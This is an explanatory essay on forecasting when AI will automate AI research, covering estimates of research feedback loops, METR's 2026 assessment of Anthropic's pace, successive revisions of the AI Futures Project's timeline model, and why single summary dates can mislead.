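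Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), the best-known attempt to measure σ for AI companies, used data on staff, computing and their relative prices at four leading companies and got two incompatible answers. Their baseline estimate of σ was about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace computing. When they allowed for experiments growing along with the leading models, the estimate was about zero, which means extra labour would be almost useless without more computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

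The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative about large models. Chan and colleagues argue that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but also that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models and might do so better with further research. If experiments do have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone.

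Computing power can grow too, though, because AI can help design better chips and the money it earns can pay for more of them. Forethought thinks improvements in chip technology would probably be enough to sustain acceleration by themselves (65%), and that producing more chips very likely would be (80%). *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

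The wider feedback loops through chips and investment are slower than the software loop, because factories and data centres take years to build. A forecaster who expects AGI within three years therefore mainly needs to consider software, while one who expects it in ten years also has to consider chips and investment.

### Training time and the limits to sustained growth

Extra labour also can't remove every delay in research, and growth can't reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Companies could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently to reach the same capability in less time. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method can go.

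Even if every generation took three months, a tenfold efficiency gain per generation would multiply efficiency by 10,000 in a year, so the time between generations doesn't by itself put AGI far away.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the claim that AI's growth will keep accelerating until it far exceeds human intelligence is extraordinary, and that its proponents haven't supplied strong enough evidence. Thorstad's reasons for doubt are that good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up, and physical resources are finite. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

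Ideas can get harder to find even when r is above 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced around five doublings of density, which puts r for chips at around 5. The gains in chess are linear only on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic in the odds of winning.

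Thorstad's point about the slowest part is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model involves two processes and AI can speed up only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute, making one a thousand times as efficient reduces the total by only about half. The feedback loop can be strong while the process AI can speed up still uses most of the compute, and then weaken, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a known limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

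Every estimate of r comes from past research, and nobody knows whether the same r would apply after another thousandfold gain. Thorstad therefore has good reason to doubt that acceleration would continue through many orders of magnitude. The objection is weaker against a forecast of AGI, because AGI could arrive during a temporary period of rapid growth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first detailed evidence from inside a leading company came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

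METR concluded, only for well-specified tasks, that progress was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast was also plausible. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

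The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that the new one adds more recent internal models. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

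The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, so outsiders can't tell whether a shift towards capabilities research contributed to the faster pace.

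A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that in July Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### How much extra labour a doubled pace requires

If AI is the main reason for the faster pace, it must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Capabilities depend on both software and computing power, and growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so the acceleration has to come from software. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, or two and a half times as fast if it supplies two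 thirds.

Software research also needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula with a = 1/2, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra takes software progress to be two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that about ten times the labour is needed at present.

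Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be evidence that AI did, and people's estimates of their own productivity aren't very reliable. Cotra works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) found that every standard economic model implied more than a twofold gain in a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and longer or less useful code would lower the estimate.

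### Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself

A doubled pace is compatible with a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration. Let g₀ be the growth rate of software efficiency that new staff and computers would support by themselves. If AI feeds back into research, each 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort enough to allow a further gain of s%. The steady growth rate g then satisfies g = g₀ + sg, which gives:

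g = g₀ / (1 − s)

The loop strength s equals r when AI does all the research and when experiments need no extra computing power. It is currently lower than r because AI supplies only part of the research effort. The table shows the eventual pace of progress for each value of s.

| Loop strength s | Eventual pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the original |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
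| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.95 | 20 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising while s stays at that level |

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop in September 2026, before METR's report. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the first coding agents. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. If the index rises by 14 points in a year, productivity would grow 3.3-fold, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a sevenfold increase.

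Software progress two and a half to three times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation, would correspond to a loop strength of 0.6 to 0.67 if the pace had settled. So the METR result is roughly what one would expect from a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. But the pace has probably not settled after only a year, and a loop with a strength above 1 could look the same at this stage. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the return from AI has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

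The rise matters more to a forecaster than the current level. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the eventual pace from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while the same increase from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10 times.

### Davidson's reading of the evidence

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it has. People often conflate these two conclusions.

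To assess the second, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages.

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because labour seems to have risen a great deal while capabilities advanced by about two years' worth of earlier progress.
- **More labour raises total research effort.** Here the change is small. Progress sped up although growth in computing for training did not, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computing. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.
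- **More research effort improves AI.** Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than before, since part of the acceleration probably came from progress getting easier.

The stages are linked, because someone who doubts that AI has added much labour must explain the faster progress by concluding that research effort produces more than expected. Davidson allows one exception, that hiring or computing for experiments might also have sped up. METR's statement about computing covers training, so it doesn't rule this out.

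METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson gives the finding only a little weight. Some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case software progress would slow if companies couldn't keep increasing their computing power.

In the first version of the post, from 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace "rules out" strong bottleneck views. By 18 November, Davidson had weakened this to say that the evidence counts only against the most extreme of those views. The later wording fits the evidence better, because a twofold speed-up is below the ceiling in every example above except the one with σ = 0.5, where reaching it would take unlimited labour. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way", and expects full automation to make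 progress much faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

### What would show whether r is above 1

The most direct test of whether r is above 1 would come after AI had automated all AI research. At a company that then held its computing power constant, each doubling of software efficiency would take less time than the last if r was above 1, and more time if r was below 1. Companies will probably keep adding computing power, so an observer would have to subtract the effect of the increase.

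Before full automation, the best evidence would be the data behind the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they use to train each model, how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would give a much better estimate of r, and the third would help show how strong the loop is. A company could also measure σ by giving similar research projects different amounts of computing power and comparing the results. If well-staffed projects with little computing power found few improvements, the case for an explosion from software alone would be much weaker.

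The trend in capabilities would take longer to settle the question. If staff and computing keep growing at their present rates and Anthropic's pace levels off at two or three times what it was, the loop strength is probably below 1. If the pace keeps rising to five and then ten times, the loop strength is either above 1 or so close to it that the difference hardly matters to a forecast of AGI.

Small differences in r would take years to detect in this way. With λ at 0.4, an r of 1.25 makes each doubling of efficiency about 5% shorter than the last, and an r of 0.83 makes each about 6% longer. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 2.2 years with the higher r and 2.8 years with the lower one. By then the doubling time would be 24% shorter or 32% longer than at the start. METR had eleven weeks of inside access to Anthropic, and its range for the company's pace was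 much wider than these changes.

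## How one published timeline model moved as its assumptions changed

Forecasting a date for AGI now requires guessing at numbers that may take years to measure. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, puts its guesses into a published model. The model combines the trend in time horizons, the chance that the trend is curving upwards, and how much AI assistance speeds up research. The forecasters have revised it several times since April 2025, and their dates first moved several years later, then most of the way back.

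### The April 2025 model

The first version of the model accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose their own settings. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal worked through the code for the simpler of the model's two methods, which has three steps.

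1. The model starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. It calculates how long the horizon takes to reach the level that each forecaster expected of a superhuman coder (ten years for Lifland, six weeks for Jurkovic), and adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast.
2. It picks a shape of growth. Lifland gave 45% to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down.
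3. It shortens the wait to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland thought AI already made algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast.

The program repeats this many times with settings drawn at random from each forecaster's ranges. With Lifland's ranges, the median date was August 2027.

The second step has a large effect. If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

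T = D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

At 2,000 working hours per year, Lifland's threshold is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes and Jurkovic's is ten. Under exponential growth, before any speed-up from AI research, reaching them takes 73 and 45 months respectively. With d = 0.9, it takes 37 and 29 months, which narrows the gap from more than two years to less than eight months.

As n grows, dⁿ shrinks to zero and the total approaches D / (1 − d), which is 45 months here. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic, with a feedback exponent p of about 1.15, and reaches its singularity after those 45 months.

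### What the critics found

titotal's main objection is that this singularity date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. The horizon could start at a nanosecond and the threshold could be a trillion years, and the curve would still get there before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar on the full model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

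Peter Johnson, another critic, explained why the median was also hard to move with ordinary changes to the settings. The super-exponential runs made up 40–45% of the total and nearly all finished early, so they largely determined the median. Lifland at first defended the result, then agreed that the behaviour at very low starting horizons was probably wrong.

The 10% figure was a guess, and the program used exactly 10% in every super-exponential run, although it varied most other settings. To show how weakly the data constrained this figure, titotal fitted two super-exponential curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

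Later data has the same problem. Between early 2025 and November 2026, the longest horizon at 50% success doubled 5.3 times in roughly 20 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, 5.3 doublings would take 19 months. On a plain exponential with a doubling time of 3.8 months, they would take 20. The two curves differ mainly after that, when the next two doublings would take just under five months on the first and nearly eight on the second.

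titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI at all, which makes no sense. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in 2022–2024.

### The reply and the corrections

The backwards test had exposed a bug. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that the code interpolated the whole speed-up between today's value and the final one, when Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Interpolating from 0.1 to 7.5 instead, then adding back the 1, gives 1.87.

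The model averages the speed of algorithmic research with a constant speed for computing power. Suppose a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace of progress, roughly the median in the model. That progress takes 31 months with the bug and 39 with the intended formula. The eight-month difference is close to the nine months by which AI Futures Project says the fix alone moved the median.

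The forecasters made other changes in response to criticism by titotal and Johnson, and a few small ones of their own. Together they moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland's reply defends the assumption of super-exponential growth and says that 45% was too little weight to give it. METR defines a task's length by how long people take, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length could have an infinite horizon. If AI reaches an infinite horizon with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Lifland also argues that very long tasks share a set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once.

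titotal doubts both arguments. METR's 80% is an absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer, even for an AI that does better than people. And today's models learn from examples, which are plentiful for one-week jobs and scarce for one-year jobs. I find the first argument for an eventual infinite horizon fairly convincing, but it doesn't help much with dates. Growth could stay close to exponential until just before the horizon shoots up, as Lifland concedes, and in that case a forecaster gets no benefit from the curve in the years that matter.

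The reply about the starting horizon is that anyone who lowers it should also lengthen the present doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a weaker AI must be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. With a horizon of one minute instead of 15, the present doubling would take 6.8 months instead of 4.5, and the singularity would be 68 months away instead of 45.

That is right if AI is actually weaker, but it doesn't cover measurement error. If all of METR's horizons were 15 times too long, the measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months, and a forecaster who kept d at 0.9 would still get 45 months. So the date is insensitive to that kind of error, but it depends on d, which nobody has measured.

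### The December 2025 model

In December 2025, the project replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts a slightly easier first milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates how AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, and learning from the results.

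In the model, d is an uncertain setting called the doubling difficulty growth factor. If d is below 1, each doubling of the time horizon needs less additional effective compute than the last. If d is 1, each needs the same amount, and if d is above 1, each needs more. Lifland estimated d by judging the relative difficulty of jumps without looking at what they implied. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. Lifland thought 0.7 was too aggressive and settled on a median of 0.92.

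The table shows how the wait, in years, depends on d in the simplest case, where effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the forecasters' estimate at the time.

| d | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.92 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | None |
| 1.05 | 5.8 | 15.2 | None |

The spread is wider in the actual model. One user set d to 1 on the project's website and got an Automated Coder in 2042. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, made the same change and got 2034, then gave 2035 in a later comment. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one setting could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

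These results are compatible because an exponential forecast depends heavily on the other settings. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the website originally showed Lifland's settings by default, so the user's 2042 result probably came from those. Another run with d at 0.99 gave January 2040, which is consistent with that explanation. Kokotajlo's settings were more optimistic throughout, with a median date of 2029 before the change. Switching to exponential growth therefore delayed the forecast by about five years with Kokotajlo's settings and by more than ten with Lifland's.

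The model also assumes that companies can't keep expanding their computing power at the current rate, so doublings late in the forecast take longer still. This is probably why the present doubling time matters so much in the exponential case. When Kokotajlo kept growth exponential but shortened the doubling time to about four months, the forecast moved from 2034 to 2030.

The new model also pushed the forecast for a superhuman coder back to December 2031. In the April version, a single run with Lifland's middle settings gave January 2027 if growth was super-exponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The delay from the first of those dates is about five years, which the forecasters broke down roughly as follows.

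- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and the interpolation bug had exaggerated the speed-up.
- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from including computing power for experiments, which the old model had left out.
- One year came from new estimates of other settings. About seven months of this reflected actual progress, since 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied.

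Only those seven months came from observing AI systems. The new model's middle settings still included super-exponential growth, so doubts about it did not cause the delay.

### From April to August 2026

The dates then started moving earlier instead of later. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR had published its new task suite and results for several new models. Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

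After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. The new threshold is still a judgement about what coding requires.

In August the forecasters stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave two reasons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon trend is super-exponential. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. METR had argued in February that direct measures such as uplift would narrow the range of dates.

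The simplest uplift model has three settings. Kokotajlo set the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

With so few doublings left, errors in the rate and the threshold change the date less. A doubling time of three and a half months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by only three or four months. The present uplift is a larger source of uncertainty. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, a figure based on a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. At five months per doubling, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives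 September 2027. This range is wide, but much narrower than 2028 to 2049.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They say they tried to choose them without looking at the results first, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased and that, in one case, Lifland saw the simple model's output before choosing uplift settings.

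The three forecasters also disagreed with one another, although they had worked on the same model and had access to the same data. After they adjusted the results for factors outside the model, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively.

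### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecast again. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI is speeding up its progress by a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

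The forecasters now predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, a later milestone than the coding ones. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

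They reached this view with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's effect on their productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much R&D work AI automates | Late 2027 |
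| Extend the rise in productivity gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The forecasters filtered the model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. This keeps the model's structure but favours combinations of settings that produce a large early speed-up. Progress continues to accelerate in the remaining futures, while most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation. This is one reason the filtered date is at least five months earlier than most of the others.

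The other reason is that in the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. Some evidence supports this. Halstead cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff had only just begun to rate AI systems' designs for new AI evaluations as borderline, and the timeline model can't be used to determine which kind of task is the better guide.

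The filtered dates moved later when the forecasters added a second requirement, a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. To go from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part of the speed-up above 1 had to double about every three months. Even that was slower than in a typical run that matched only the November figure. The February 2027 date therefore depends on runs in which the speed-up came on more abruptly than the forecasters think it did.

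I would put more weight on the simple extrapolations for that reason, though they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because several draw on Anthropic's own figures or its staff's reports. Another weakness of the filtered model is that it relies on METR's central estimate, when METR also thought a total pace of 1.3 times the old one was plausible. If 1.3 is correct, AI's contribution is only about 1.2, and filtering for 1.7 keeps the wrong simulations.

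Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They investigated why the results differed so much from their model's predictions, but reached no firm conclusion. Forecasters who don't use the model also changed their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and that many others remain sceptical.

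### Davidson's takeoff model

Much of the AI Futures Model's design comes from a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson estimated how much effective compute AI would need to automate the whole economy, then simulated how quickly companies would reach that level as AI took over more of the research. With the original settings, full automation came in about 2040. Another forecaster later updated the model without changing its basic structure, and the date moved to about 2030.

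Two inputs account for the ten-year difference. The original version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's later estimates implied about twelvefold. A billionfold increase takes 23 years at a constant 2.5-fold a year and just over eight at twelvefold. Changing this input alone moved the model's date for full automation to late 2034.

The update also assumed that AI systems from 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI R&D tasks. This lowered the estimated requirement from about a billion times their effective compute to about 200,000 times. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. After the update allowed for limits on spending, the average was 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

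The first change is based on data, although better research could have revealed part of the problem earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts with what happened. Both were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. In the 2020 report, Cotra had admitted to "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The 2.5% figure is a judgement and, according to the update, is hard to ground in evidence.

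### Where the changes came from

The table sorts each revision by cause. The milestones differ, so the dates in one row aren't directly comparable with those in another.

| Revision | Change | New data | Corrected errors | Changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the April 2025 model | Superhuman coder: August 2027 to November 2029 | Little | At least nine months | Much of the rest |
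| December 2025 | Superhuman coder: January 2027 to December 2031 | About seven months | Part of the two years from AI's effect on research | Most of the rest, including slower growth in inputs |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster doubling time | None reported | Threshold cut from three years to one |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Uplift surveys and revenue | Minor | Less reliance on time horizons |
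| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: now likely in 2027 | METR's assessment | Cause of the miss unknown | More reliance on simple extrapolations |
| Update of Davidson's model | Full automation: about 2040 to about 2030 | Faster growth in effective compute | Algorithmic progress set too low | Share of R&D that AI can already do |

The forecast dates moved later in 2025 mostly because the forecasters revised their model, and earlier in 2026 mostly because of events. The forecasters hardly changed their view of the shape of growth, d, which is the assumption that affects the date most. They began with a 45% probability that d was 0.9 and later chose a median of 0.92, while saying that super-exponential growth deserved more weight. The swings therefore understate how uncertain the date is, since the dates could have moved by another decade if the forecasters had also changed their minds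 about d.

### Whether the swings discredit the model

titotal's conclusion is that nobody should base important decisions on models like this. In physics, a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data, and the April 2025 version had neither. A program with this many settings and so little data can produce almost any date, and its charts make guesses look like measurements. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast on the grounds that it would be just as shaky.

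A bug that shifted the *AI 2027* model's forecast by nine months went unnoticed until an outsider ran the model backwards, a test the forecasters admit they hadn't tried. The best-known chart from *AI 2027* was a separate illustration, not output from the model. It was meant to make each doubling 15% easier instead of 10%, and it had a bug of its own. Two members of the project still cited new METR results as support for the forecast because those results fell near the chart's curve.

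AI Futures Project replies that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. People deciding whether to go to law school already rely on some view of when AGI will come, even if they never state it. Writing that view down as a model lets other people find the mistakes. titotal could find the bug because the code was public, and METR could show that d controlled the result because d was a setting anyone could change. Kokotajlo and Lifland then gave more weight to a measure that depends much less on d.

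The November failure is harder to excuse as normal revision. Events given a 4% chance sometimes happen, but this forecast covered less than three months and concerned the quantity that drives the model, and the other two forecasters thought the outcome even less likely. Still, the short-range forecast of the speed-up was definite enough to fail, so the forecasters learned within months that something in the model was wrong. By contrast, Lifland's December 2025 range for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and almost nothing in the next few years could contradict it.

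On balance, the record is good evidence against trusting any one of the published dates, but only weak evidence against building such models. An accurate date wouldn't show that the model behind it was sound, either. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the April 2025 version will have come closer than the corrected model that replaced it, even though it had a bug and left out diminishing returns.

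## Why a mean, median or most likely date can mislead a decision-maker

The AI Futures Project's model, like most forecasting models, produces a probability distribution over many years, but the public usually hears a single date. That date may be the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely date). For AGI, the three can be more than a decade apart, so a single date can seriously mislead a decision-maker even when the distribution behind it is sound.

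### Three summaries of one distribution

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AGI will arrive within ten years, and thinks the wait is as likely to be under five years as over twenty. This is a natural way to be unsure about exponential growth, because the wait is a doubling time multiplied by a number of doublings, and errors in the two multiply. Five years is five years earlier than the midpoint, but twenty is ten years later, so the late dates are more spread out than the early ones, and the distribution is right-skewed.

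The table uses a standard distribution of this kind, the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. That logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 3.7 and 27 years.

| Summary | Meaning | Wait | Chance that AGI comes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The peak of the distribution | 3.7 years | 16% |
| Median | Even odds on either side | 10 years | 50% |
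| Mean | The average, weighted by probability | 16.5 years | 69% |

If the median is M and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the mode is M × e^(−σ²) and the mean is M × e^(σ²/2). With a median of 10 years and σ at 0.2 instead of 1, the mode, median and mean would be 9.6, 10 and 10.2 years away, and it would hardly matter which one the forecaster reported.

Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) describes a real forecast with this shape, Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

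The mode also depends on how one divides up time. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The most likely year, 2028, was therefore outside the most likely term, which begins in January 2029. The median stays the same however one groups the years.

AI Futures Project adds that slower growth in computing power and research staff in later years lengthens the right tail further. Evidence for a later date can therefore leave a forecaster less certain, because the remaining probability is spread over more years.

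### How people read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) called its story a "best guess" about superhuman AI, but many people took the year in the title as a firm forecast. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 and Eli Lifland's as 2031 when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the group began drafting in January 2024. His median moved to 2028 two months before publication, but the title stayed the same.

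The confusion mattered in January 2026, when newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their dates. Several articles compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output at its middle settings. If 2027 is read as mid-2027, the change to Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half.

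The forecasters emailed each publication, but according to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. The forecasters were partly responsible, and they admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario was meant to show what its authors thought was most likely, but he did not specify whether that meant the median or the mode.

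Lifland also said that many of the story's details were individually unlikely. For example, the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that its AI systems develop. A story that follows the most likely path can still be very improbable as a whole. If it has ten independent turning points, and the most likely outcome at each has a 70% chance, the chance of all ten outcomes occurring is about 3%.

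The date a model gives when each input is set to its median can differ a lot from the median date of the full simulation. Suppose AGI requires two independent advances, each with a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Setting both to their medians gives AGI in five years, but the chance that both have arrived by then is 25%.

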